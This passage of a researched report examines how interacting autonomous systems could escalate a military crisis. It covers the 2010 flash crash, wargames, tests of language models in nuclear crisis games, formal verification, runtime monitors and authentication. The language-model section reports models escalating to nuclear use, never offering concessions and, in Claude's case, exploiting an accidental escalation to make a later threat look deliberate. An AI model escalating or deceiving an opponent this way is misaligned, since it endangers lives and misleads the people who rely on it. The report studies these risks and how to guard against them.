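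The flash crash in US markets on 6 May 2010 involved many more programs and took minutes instead of weeks. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. Investors were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement on the findings by Chilton, a regulator. Then one investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth more than $4 billion.

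The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to the official report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. This raised the volume without bringing in new buyers, and the higher volume made the program sell faster under its 9 per cent rule.

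The rule would have looked cautious in an ordinary market. Each time a contract the program had sold changed hands, it added to the trading volume, which led the program to sell another 0.09 of a contract a minute later. A contract would have to change hands more than eleven times in a minute for the program's sales to sustain themselves. Hot-potato trading could do damage below that rate, because any rise in volume made the program sell faster into a market with few real buyers.

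Between 2.41 and 2.44 p.m. the futures fell by about 3 per cent. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The selling firm's program followed its instructions throughout.

### What carries over to a war

Some analysts fear a "flash war", in which rival armed forces' machines escalate as quickly as the trading programs did. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a study of crisis games with experienced national security staff, raises the question of what the Cuban Missile Crisis would have looked like at machine speed. The mechanism is the same in war as in markets, but some differences between the two raise the danger and others lower it.

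Every trading program receives a price as the same number, whereas a navy estimates a rival's readiness from sensors that may be wrong. Profnath's owner could undo the damage by typing in a lower price, but nobody can undo an interceptor's hit on an aircraft. An exchange can also impose a circuit breaker, an automatic halt in trading, on everyone who trades there, but nobody has comparable authority over two rival fleets.

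A price can rise without limit, but a ship has a fixed number of launchers and a missile-defence system cannot start an invasion. A military loop therefore stops at the most violent action the machines can take without a person's approval. If that action is switching on a radar, the loop ends with many radars on, and people decide what happens next. If the machines may fire, the loop can end with casualties before anyone has decided anything.

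*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate between systems with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure between systems with different goals. Collusion, which matters mostly in markets, is cooperation between systems that ought to compete. The two allied ships in the strait are at risk of miscoordination, which shared design and joint tests could reduce, while the allied ship and the patrol vessel are at risk of conflict.

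The same taxonomy lists seven factors that can lead to these failures. Two of them apply to the arithmetic above. Hammond and colleagues call feedback between systems that adapt to each other "destabilising dynamics", and place the spread of a small error through a group of machines under "network effects". The other five are private information, difficulty making credible commitments, competition that favours undesirable behaviour, goals or abilities that appear only in a group, and new weaknesses for attackers to exploit.

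The taxonomy draws on real events, earlier research and some new experiments, but it does not estimate how often these failures will happen. Two of its observations apply directly to armed forces: developers test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact, and a machine that does exactly what its owner wants can still end up in a conflict if the owners' interests differ.

### RAND's wargame

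Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, built a wargame around this problem and published it in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Wong described the set-up in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and used those settings to signal resolve. The designers wanted to know whether a crisis would escalate at machine speed if decisions were made that fast.

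An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan describes the game move by move. China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not modern enough to depend much on the system. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, which China watched without taking any action.

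China's AI next directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. China may have considered both attacks fairly safe because neither killed anyone. Japan and the United States decided they had had enough and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

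Wong said the designers had thought robots might destroy one another without anybody caring much, but after the first deaths "it was a different game". In the game, China fired a full-scale missile attack at the fleets near the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew, China declared victory, and the game ended, though the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

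RAND lists among its findings that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Its account gives better evidence that the escalation was inadvertent than that speed caused it, since it does not link any particular exchange to machines acting too fast for people to keep up. RAND attributes the escalation to the unclear reasons for the machines' behaviour and to the low psychological barrier to attacking something with nobody aboard, as China did twice. When missile defences had full autonomy in the exercise, nothing happened.

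Japan and the United States mostly had people making decisions and machines at risk of attack, which RAND considered less likely to escalate the crisis than China's arrangement. China relied more on machines for decisions and had people at risk, so its moves were harder to predict and its losses gave it more reason to retaliate. But the more cautious arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting while China decided when to escalate.

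A single game can reveal a path to escalation that its designers had not thought of. Wong quoted the strategist Thomas Schelling's remark that even very intelligent people cannot list things that have not occurred to them. One game cannot show how likely that path is, since other players might have ignored the sunken cargo ship. The autonomous weapons were also imaginary, so their speed and behaviour were assumptions of the game, not evidence about real equipment.

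In a later game, a machine's caution led to an attack. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) put a team playing China against two versions of the US National Security Council, one led by people and the other by AI. The team attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu when it faced the AI council, which had signalled that it aimed to minimise confrontation. It backed down against the human council, which seemed readier to fight. The China team consisted of Americans, who may have guessed wrongly how Chinese leaders would act. Still, the result casts doubt on the arithmetic model's assumption that a lower multiplier is always safer, because a human opponent may see a low multiplier as an opportunity.

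### Language models as opposing states

Since 2024 researchers have run crisis games in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the states. In an early and much-cited experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), one model at a time played all eight imaginary nations, choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. All five models tested, now long out of date, escalated to some degree, with no predictable pattern.

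In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of that game to see how easily a user could reduce escalation. They chose a small model with little safety training, expecting it to be hard to restrain. Lowering the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to write out de-escalation strategies before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work were premature. Their results come from one model and ten runs of each version, and every nation in a run received the same instruction, whereas a real state can write instructions only for its own machine.

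*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment in which different models oppose each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models had to announce an intention and choose an action without seeing the other's choice, and the action could differ from the announced intention. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

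The models used nuclear weapons far more readily than any government has since 1945. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne could observe the aftermath of 268 nuclear-level moves, and the opponent stepped down after only a quarter of them. In the arithmetic model, this means the product of the multipliers was usually at least 1.

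Payne's game included a version of the false reading, in which the software occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only the model whose action had changed was informed that it was an accident. At least one such accident happened in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a nuclear choice that was already extreme. Models sometimes tried to exploit their accidents. Claude, for example, reasoned that an opponent unaware of the accident might see Claude's next, deliberate nuclear threat as part of a plan.

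Deadlines also mattered. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of games without one. In the games without a deadline, it was so restrained that its opponents took advantage of it and it lost every time. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Even so, a navy that tested such a model only in games without deadlines would have underestimated how readily it would escalate.

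Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that games between language models are not wargames, because wargames exist to study how people make decisions. They attribute the models' aggression to training texts full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the rules of the games cause the escalation instead. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, they simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and let the models set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Because they ran each version only a few times, League and Dawson say they cannot tell which explanation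 is right. But governments give their forces objectives, so escalation that depends on an explicit objective would still be a problem in practice.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test without an opponent, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which uses a game between two fictional nations, some models recommended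 a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Because the benchmark asks each question separately, it cannot show how two models would escalate in response to each other, a limit it shares with the test against a passive target. Its results do show that a language model has no fixed multiplier. The model's reaction to the same event can change with the country it is advising, the wording of the question and chance, so engineers could not rely on a single measurement.

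### The case against a flash war

Sceptics can argue persuasively that an incident leads to war only if political leaders decide that it should. That may be why Horowitz and colleagues knew of no accidental war, and why the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 did not lead to a wider war between Iran and the United States. Even in RAND's game, people decided to sink the submarine. The argument is weaker for the incident itself, because machines with permission to fire could act first. Leaders who must then respond to deaths have fewer options than they had before.

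Another objection is that faster decisions would shorten each round of a military loop only slightly, because moving ships or aircraft often takes most of the time. Suppose a flotilla needs an hour to reach a position that forces a response, and a staff needs five minutes to choose one. Software that decides instantly shortens the round from 65 minutes to 60. Trading programs had no such delay, because their actions were messages. The objection fails when the military action is also close to a signal, such as switching on a radar, or when the forces are very near each other. In the strait, a missile twenty kilometres away arrives in a little over a minute, so the captain's forty seconds of thought make up much of the round.

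Better information can also calm a crisis. Data from working satellites and radars ended the 1979 alarm within minutes, and a machine that compared these sources faster would have ended it sooner. In the arithmetic model, this means removing the false reading before anyone responds to it. The multipliers stay the same, so a pair that is unstable with perfect sensors remains unstable.

Predictable machines might even be steadier than people. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade by autonomous vessels that will attack any foreign ship that comes within a set distance. If the vessels reliably do so and the approaching side knows it, both sides understand exactly how close a ship can come before it is attacked. Sacks considers this the most stable of four cases. In the others, the vessels are unpredictable, the approaching side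 does not know what they will do, or both.

The arrangement prevents gradual escalation because the vessels do not react until a ship crosses the line, but it is vulnerable to false readings near the line. Sacks also doubts that the United States and China are close to meeting the conditions, since both keep their autonomous weapons secret and combat often differs from the situations in which developers tested them. He adds that machines may make starting a fight politically easier by putting fewer lives at risk.

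### Where the danger remains

These objections make a war started entirely by software look unlikely, but they are weaker in some settings. The Sasakawa article sorts autonomous systems by whether they have a physical body and how fast they must decide. The objections apply least to cyber defence and electronic warfare (jamming and countering it), because nothing physical has to travel, a defender who waits for a person to decide may be too late, and the other side may mistake a defensive measure for preparation for an attack.

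Missile defences on crewed ships come next. The article rates them less escalatory than offensive weapons because they mostly shoot at incoming targets. But they combine machine decisions with people at risk, the arrangement that worried RAND most, and the US directive on autonomous weapons exempts many of them from senior review. The risk is greatest where rival ships operate within a few minutes' missile flight of each other and each side's defences can detect the other's.

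Planning software is slower and leaves the decision with a person, so it is less likely to cause a flash war. It can still be part of a loop if both sides' staffs use it to draw up responses to each other's moves. In Payne's games, the models could choose concessions, but none ever did. A leader who saw only such a model's recommendations might never learn that a concession was available.

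## How far can interacting machines be checked before and during use?

Before a crisis, a navy can look for dangerous reactions between machines by running them together many times or by proving mathematically that certain events cannot happen. It can also fit simple devices that interrupt a dangerous sequence once it has begun. These methods have worked best in aviation, where engineers know the rules every machine follows and no aircraft is trying to exploit those rules, whereas in a military crisis engineers know only their own side's rules.

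### What failure-free trials can show

Suppose a defensive system goes through n realistic, independent trials and never fires on a friendly aircraft. If the chance of that failure in any one trial is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence, showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 clean trials, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000, or 82 years at ten a day. If the system fails once, the total needed rises to about 474,000 trials.

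Armed forces need failure rates that low. If each of the roughly 41,000 coalition sorties over Iraq in 2003 had passed one Patriot battery once, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have caused about four shootdowns, twice the actual number. The Army would have needed 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a higher rate.

A computer can simulate 300,000 encounters in far less time, but the result then applies to the simulator. Any such bound also holds only for the conditions tested. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* describes a rifle that hardly ever jams in a laboratory, jams more often in a swamp or a sandy desert, and jams more often still if the soldier doesn't clean it. The article concludes that a weapon's reliability can be stated only for a given task, place and user. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that weapons using AI are harder to test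 than rifles, because their tasks are more complex and their failures harder to predict. Strictly, the count of test encounters must also restart after any software update that changes the system's behaviour.

Testing how machines interact takes many more trials than testing each type alone. Ten types of machine form 45 pairs, so 300,000 trials per pair come to 13.5 million. Pairwise tests would still miss faults that appear only when three machines interact.

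The US Navy ran into faults of this kind in 2025 with only a few boats. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of a California harbour when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent it. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* later reported that a person had sent the command.

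In another test the following month, a drone boat built by Saronic stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, a boat from a competitor, BlackSea, hit it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software that steered them. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of that software.

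That explanation rests on one anonymous source. If it is right, the faults lay partly in how the two companies' products interacted, and testing each product alone might not have revealed them. The Navy learned of the problem in trials rather than in a war, and nobody was badly hurt. But these boats were all on the same side, and their makers could have shared all their code.

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* endorses a partial remedy called graded autonomy. A force lets a system do a few low-risk tasks unsupervised and adds more as evidence accumulates, much as a hospital does with a trainee doctor. This suits a supply truck, which can build up thousands of hours of use in peacetime. A missile-defence system may go years without meeting a real missile, so its routine hours are little evidence of how well it would intercept one.

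### Checking every case in a model

Model checking replaces trials with an exhaustive search of a simplified description. It has four steps:

1. Engineers describe each machine as a set of states, with rules for moving from one to another.
2. They write down a property that must always hold.
3. A program starts from the initial state and lists every combination of states the machines can reach in one step, then in two, and so on until it finds no new ones.
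4. If a combination breaks the property, the program prints the sequence that led to it. If none does, the property holds in every case the model covers.

In a model of the strait, the allied ship and the rival's patrol vessel each have three states: quiet, guidance radar on, and firing. Each vessel switches on its radar if its sensors report a missile or detect the other's radar. Once its own radar is on, it fires if its sensors report a missile while the other's radar is also on. The property to check is that neither vessel fires unless a missile exists. Suppose there is no missile, but a sensor may give a false alarm at any time, and only one event happens per step.

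The pair has nine joint states, and the program finds a violation after three steps. A false alarm switches on the allied radar, the patrol vessel responds by switching on its own, and a second false alarm makes the allied ship fire. If the engineers forget to include false alarms in the model, neither vessel ever leaves the quiet state, and the program correctly confirms that the property holds for that model.

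Real systems are much larger. Ten machines with 100 states each have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, joint states. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,200 years, and an eleventh machine would multiply that by 100. Good tools avoid much of this work by treating similar states as one and ignoring the order of events where it has no effect. They still work less well for speeds and positions, which vary continuously and so cannot be listed one by one.

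Engineers can also avoid building the joint model by using assume-guarantee contracts. In each contract, a machine's designers state what they assume about its surroundings and what they guarantee it will do if the assumption holds. Engineers prove that each machine meets its own contract, then check that the other machines' guarantees satisfy its assumptions. Ten machines then need ten small proofs and a comparison of their contracts.

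The two allied ships could use such contracts. The first ship's designers might guarantee that every track their ship sends is labeled with the sensor that produced it. The second ship's designers might assume this and guarantee that their ship switches on its guidance radar only when two different sensors support a track. One faulty radar then cannot cause the second ship to switch on its guidance radar, however many times the network repeats the faulty report.

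If two ships' contracts are circular, with each guaranteeing restraint only while the other is restrained, both ships could start firing at the same moment without breaching either contract. Engineers rule this out by proving that each ship keeps its guarantee at the start, and at each later step if the other has kept its own guarantee at every earlier step. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) describes related methods that the avionics company Rockwell Collins developed for splitting up the verification of a system's architecture and applied in a NASA-funded project.

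The allied navy has no contract stating how the patrol vessel will behave. It could assume that the vessel will never fire first, but a proof based on that assumption no longer holds if the assumption fails, and the proof gives the crew no way to detect the failure. If the navy instead assumes that the vessel may do anything, its engineers could still prove useful facts about their own ship, such as that it never fires on a single sensor's report, but they could not prove that the encounter will end peacefully. The two Amazon sellers were in a similar position because neither had the other's pricing rule. Anyone with both rules could have found the price spiral in minutes.

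### Collision avoidance between airliners

Airliners come much closer to meeting the conditions for a proof. Both crews in an encounter want to avoid a collision, and international rules require large aircraft to carry compatible equipment. The current system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates how soon they will come close and, if necessary, instructs the pilot to climb or descend.

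When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate. The first to choose a direction sends its choice to the other, which then selects the opposite. If both choose the same direction at once, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses. This is in effect a contract, and the designers settled the tie-break in advance.

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed a successor, ACAS X, which chooses its advice differently, using a huge table of scores for possible advisories. An optimisation program computed the scores in advance from estimates of how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn. Nobody can check such a table by reading it. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked it as part of the development programme and described how in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015).

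They first defined "safe regions", the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows a given advisory will never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that these regions were correct for every flight path their model allowed. Then they compared the regions with the table's advice at all 648.6 billion points.

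Assuming the pilot takes three seconds to respond, 97.7 per cent of the points were either safe or ones where no other advisory would have helped. At the other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion points, a different advisory would have been provably safer. In one example, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and will close that distance in about 22 seconds. The other aircraft is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet a minute, while the pilot's own is climbing at the same rate. If both continue like this, they cross in altitude after 12 seconds and pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advisory is not to climb. The pilot's aircraft levels off, and the other one descends to within 67 feet of it.

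Jeannin and colleagues traced that error largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers began improving. Many of the other counterexamples were less serious because the model treated each advisory as permanent, whereas ACAS X can revise its advice every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the proof to advisories that are safe only if a later one corrects them.

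The 2015 proof assumed perfect sensor data and a second aircraft flying in a straight line at constant speed, with no collision-avoidance system. It therefore did not cover coordination between two devices, which is the part most relevant to the interaction problem. The theorem also requires a safe starting position. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the theorem and keeps this condition.

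Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft could change course and might get in the way, through confusion or even malice. They proved that under stated conditions the pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision. One condition limits how sharply the other aircraft can climb or dive. This limit is needed because no manoeuvre is certain to work against a more agile aircraft, and anti-ship missiles are designed to be more agile than any ship.

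| What the proofs need | Between airliners | Between rival warships |
|---|---|---|
| The other side's position and speed | Transponders report altitude, and crews have no reason to falsify it | Jamming, decoys and radio silence can hide or distort both |
| Limits on its manoeuvres | Known from the type of aircraft | Often secret |
| An exact definition of failure | Closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically | Disputed, since one side's precaution may look like an attack |
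| Its aims | To avoid a collision | Possibly to provoke a reaction |

Even between airliners, coordination between TCAS devices can leave out the air traffic controller. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo jet with a crew of two were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions and repeated his own. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

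Each TCAS unit had given correct advice, and an attempt to prove that the units coordinated correctly would have succeeded. But the coordination depended on pilots following the advice, and it did not include the controller, who could tell them to do the opposite. Seventeen months earlier, a similar conflict between a controller's instructions and TCAS advice had nearly caused two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people to collide. About 100 of those people were injured when one crew dived to avoid the other jet.

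After the Überlingen collision, international rules made it clear that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance device even when a controller disagrees, and engineers improved the device's ability to reverse its advice if the other aircraft does not comply. Navies can also decide in advance which source to follow, but they can't simply adopt the rule that the device takes precedence. When the cruiser Gettysburg fired on its own carrier's jets, the ship's tactical picture was wrong and the person on the radio was right.

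### What AI-written proofs have changed

Until recently, a proof usually took too much work to be practical. The ACAS X proof needed hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which automated part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* puts the effort to verify seL4, a small operating-system core, at twenty years.

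AI has sharply reduced that effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether any crash it. Claude turned each test into a mathematical statement covering every input up to a set size and wrote a proof, which a separate program, Rocq, then checked.

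The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Nobody has to read them all, because a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof, so it does no harm if the AI writes nonsense (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). The method also found bugs that years of testing had missed. One appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

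The following month, a Google DeepMind team proved that the compiled encryption code in the messaging app Signal matches its specification. Its AI agents wrote millions of lines of proof and flagged 1 per cent of the code for people to review, according to Tom's Hardware.

A navy could use such proofs to remove many of the coding errors that attackers exploit in data links and fusion software, but it would first have to extend them. The October guarantees cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They also apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, and few command systems work that way.

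As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test by Anthropic on 21 known bugs in which software broke a rule it was supposed to follow. In one method, the model Claude Mythos 5 was asked to reason through an informal proof that the code was correct. It found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the rules from the code, and all 21 when researchers supplied the rules. Metz, discussing new companies that sell AI verification in *Cyber Defence*, also says that someone must first specify how a program should behave, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will happen in use.

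A proof can also cover less than people suppose. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, examined a bug in a system whose developers had announced that its core components were formally verified, and explained that the proofs covered only parts of the system. When Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model produced a reply, it would not promise that the published paper, the formal description and the running code all match, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

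The main difficulty with the interaction problem is that nobody has written the specification. One of the Amazon sellers could have proved that its program always undercut the competitor, and the price of the book would still have spiralled. Likewise, engineers could prove what the allied ship's software does for every possible radar input, but the proof would not cover what the patrol vessel's crew will do when they detect the ship's radar.

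Learned components are hard to verify for a related reason. *Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (Claviere, 2020) describes a version of ACAS X, called ACAS Xu, in which a 2.4-megabyte neural network replaced two gigabytes of tables. Such a network takes a few numbers, such as distance and speed, and engineers can define a safe output geometrically, so researchers have been able to prove properties of it. A network that looks for missiles in camera images takes millions of pixels, and nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a missile. A proof might establish that slightly brighter light never changes the network's answer, but not that the answer is right.

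### Monitors that step in

If engineers cannot prove that a complex system is safe, they can surround it with simpler parts that they can prove safe. A runtime monitor checks one limit, such as the minimum distance to an obstacle, and switches control to a backup that does one simple thing well when the main controller is about to break that limit. Only the monitor and the backup need a proof, so the main controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

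In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues proposed a checker for ACAS X that would compare each advisory with the safe regions during flight and replace unsafe advisories with safe ones. Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues went further in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, with a controller that chooses among sequences of actions and combines them in ways that stay safe indefinitely, provided the model's assumptions hold. An operator can change the controller's priorities while it is running.

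A monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a drone boat travels at 15 metres a second, takes one second to react, and then slows by 2 metres a second every second. It needs 71 metres to stop, so the monitor must intervene at least that far from a rock. If the obstacle is another boat approaching at the same speed, that boat covers a further 128 metres while the drone boat stops, so the monitor must intervene at about 199 metres. This second distance depends on an assumption about the speed of someone else's boat, and it is too short if that boat is twice as fast.

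The best military example is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in 2014. The software compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is about to become unavoidable, it rolls the jet upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited it with saving at least ten pilots.

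Counting each of those rescues means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a dive. The designers made the system wait until almost the last moment, because pilots would have switched off one that kept interrupting them. Its task also suits a monitor unusually well, because the ground doesn't move and isn't an adversary, and pulling up is nearly always safe. The system depends on a stored map, as the planners of the Minab strike apparently did, but hills change much less often than buildings.

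### Circuit breakers and logs

Stock exchanges use a cruder kind of monitor. During the flash crash of May 2010, the futures exchange's software paused trading in the S&P 500 contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The pause worked by giving buyers time to return, and no one had to diagnose the cause of the crash first.

Circuit breakers can also make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. The authorities then suspended it.

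An armed force can impose a circuit breaker only on its own machines, for example by requiring an officer's approval before readiness rises above a set level. One side's limit can still help both. In the feedback model with both multipliers at 1.1, capping one side's readiness at 10 stops the other's at 12. The capped side must accept slightly lower readiness than its rival, and a rival that knows the cap may plan around it. A rival that expects a complete pause might rush to act before it, as the Chinese investors did, or might attack during it.

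A log helps people find out afterwards what happened, though it cannot prevent events, and it is most useful if nobody can alter it undetected. A tamper-evident log uses a hash, a short code that a program computes from a piece of data and that changes if the data change at all. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and correcting the stored hash creates the same mismatch one entry later. Anyone else who holds a copy of the latest hash can detect even a rewrite of the whole chain.

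Anthropic uses hashes in a similar way for software flaws that it has found but not yet disclosed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company publishes a hash when it records a finding and releases the text once disclosure is possible. Outsiders can then use the hash to check that the text is the original. If the company withdraws a finding, the hash and date stay on the page.

Hashes cannot prove that an entry was true when a machine wrote it. A log from the Gettysburg would have preserved the data from the ship's faulty identification equipment. But recordings can correct people's accounts, as those from the Vincennes did.

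### What a weapon under attack can fall back on

A monitor needs a safe action to switch to. A fighter can pull up and a trading program can stop trading, but a warship's missile defence may have no safe action. If it stops firing when a real missile is approaching, the ship may sink, and if it keeps firing at a false track, it may kill an airliner's passengers. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* suggests that a system should fail "gracefully", without causing harm or jeopardising the wider operation. Those two aims can conflict in missile defence, so designers must decide in advance which mistake to risk.

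The choice is easier when nobody is aboard. A drone boat that loses contact or receives contradictory data can stop firing and sail away, and the worst result is the loss of a boat. Cautious automation may therefore suit uncrewed vessels better than crewed ones. But an opponent who discovers the rule can send the boat home by jamming its radio link.

A crewed ship needs a fallback that still protects the crew. The ship could start with measures that are unlikely to hurt anyone else, such as changing course, releasing decoys or turning its launchers. It could then restrict automatic fire to objects that its own sensors show approaching it and that are so close that further delay would be fatal.

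Suppose the missile in the strait travels at 300 metres a second and the captain must launch an interceptor before it is eight kilometres away. If the missile is 20 kilometres away, the captain has 40 seconds to launch. If the guidance radar needs five seconds to lock on, the crew can keep it off for the first 35. During that time the drone's camera can look again, and the patrol vessel has no guidance radar to react to. Waiting might also have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003.

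The restriction would not prevent every mistake. Aircraft returning to a carrier also fly towards the ships around it, so the Gettysburg's crew might still have fired. Waiting also uses up the time needed to fire a second interceptor if the first one misses, and the ship could be lost if several missiles attack at once. An opponent who learned the firing distance could repeatedly send cheap drones up to it, to wear out the crew or to make a real attack look like another feint.

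## How can a force tell that a message comes from a genuine, untampered device?

A captain can hold fire until the ship's own sensors confirm a threat, but the drone's pictures and the allied ship's tracks arrive by radio, and an opponent with a suitable transmitter can try to imitate them. Two cryptographic checks help. Authentication proves that a message came from the holder of a given key and that nobody altered it. Attestation provides signed evidence of what software a device is running and how it is configured. Neither proves that a report is true, because a genuine drone with approved software may have photographed the wrong stretch of sea.

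### Keys, signatures and freshness

Suppose the drone in the strait reports a clear sea to its ship. Authentication then takes five steps:

1. Before the flight, technicians store a secret number, the private key, in the drone and a matching public key in the ship's computer.
2. The drone's software writes the report and adds the time.
3. It uses the private key to compute a signature, a string of digits that nobody without that key can feasibly produce.
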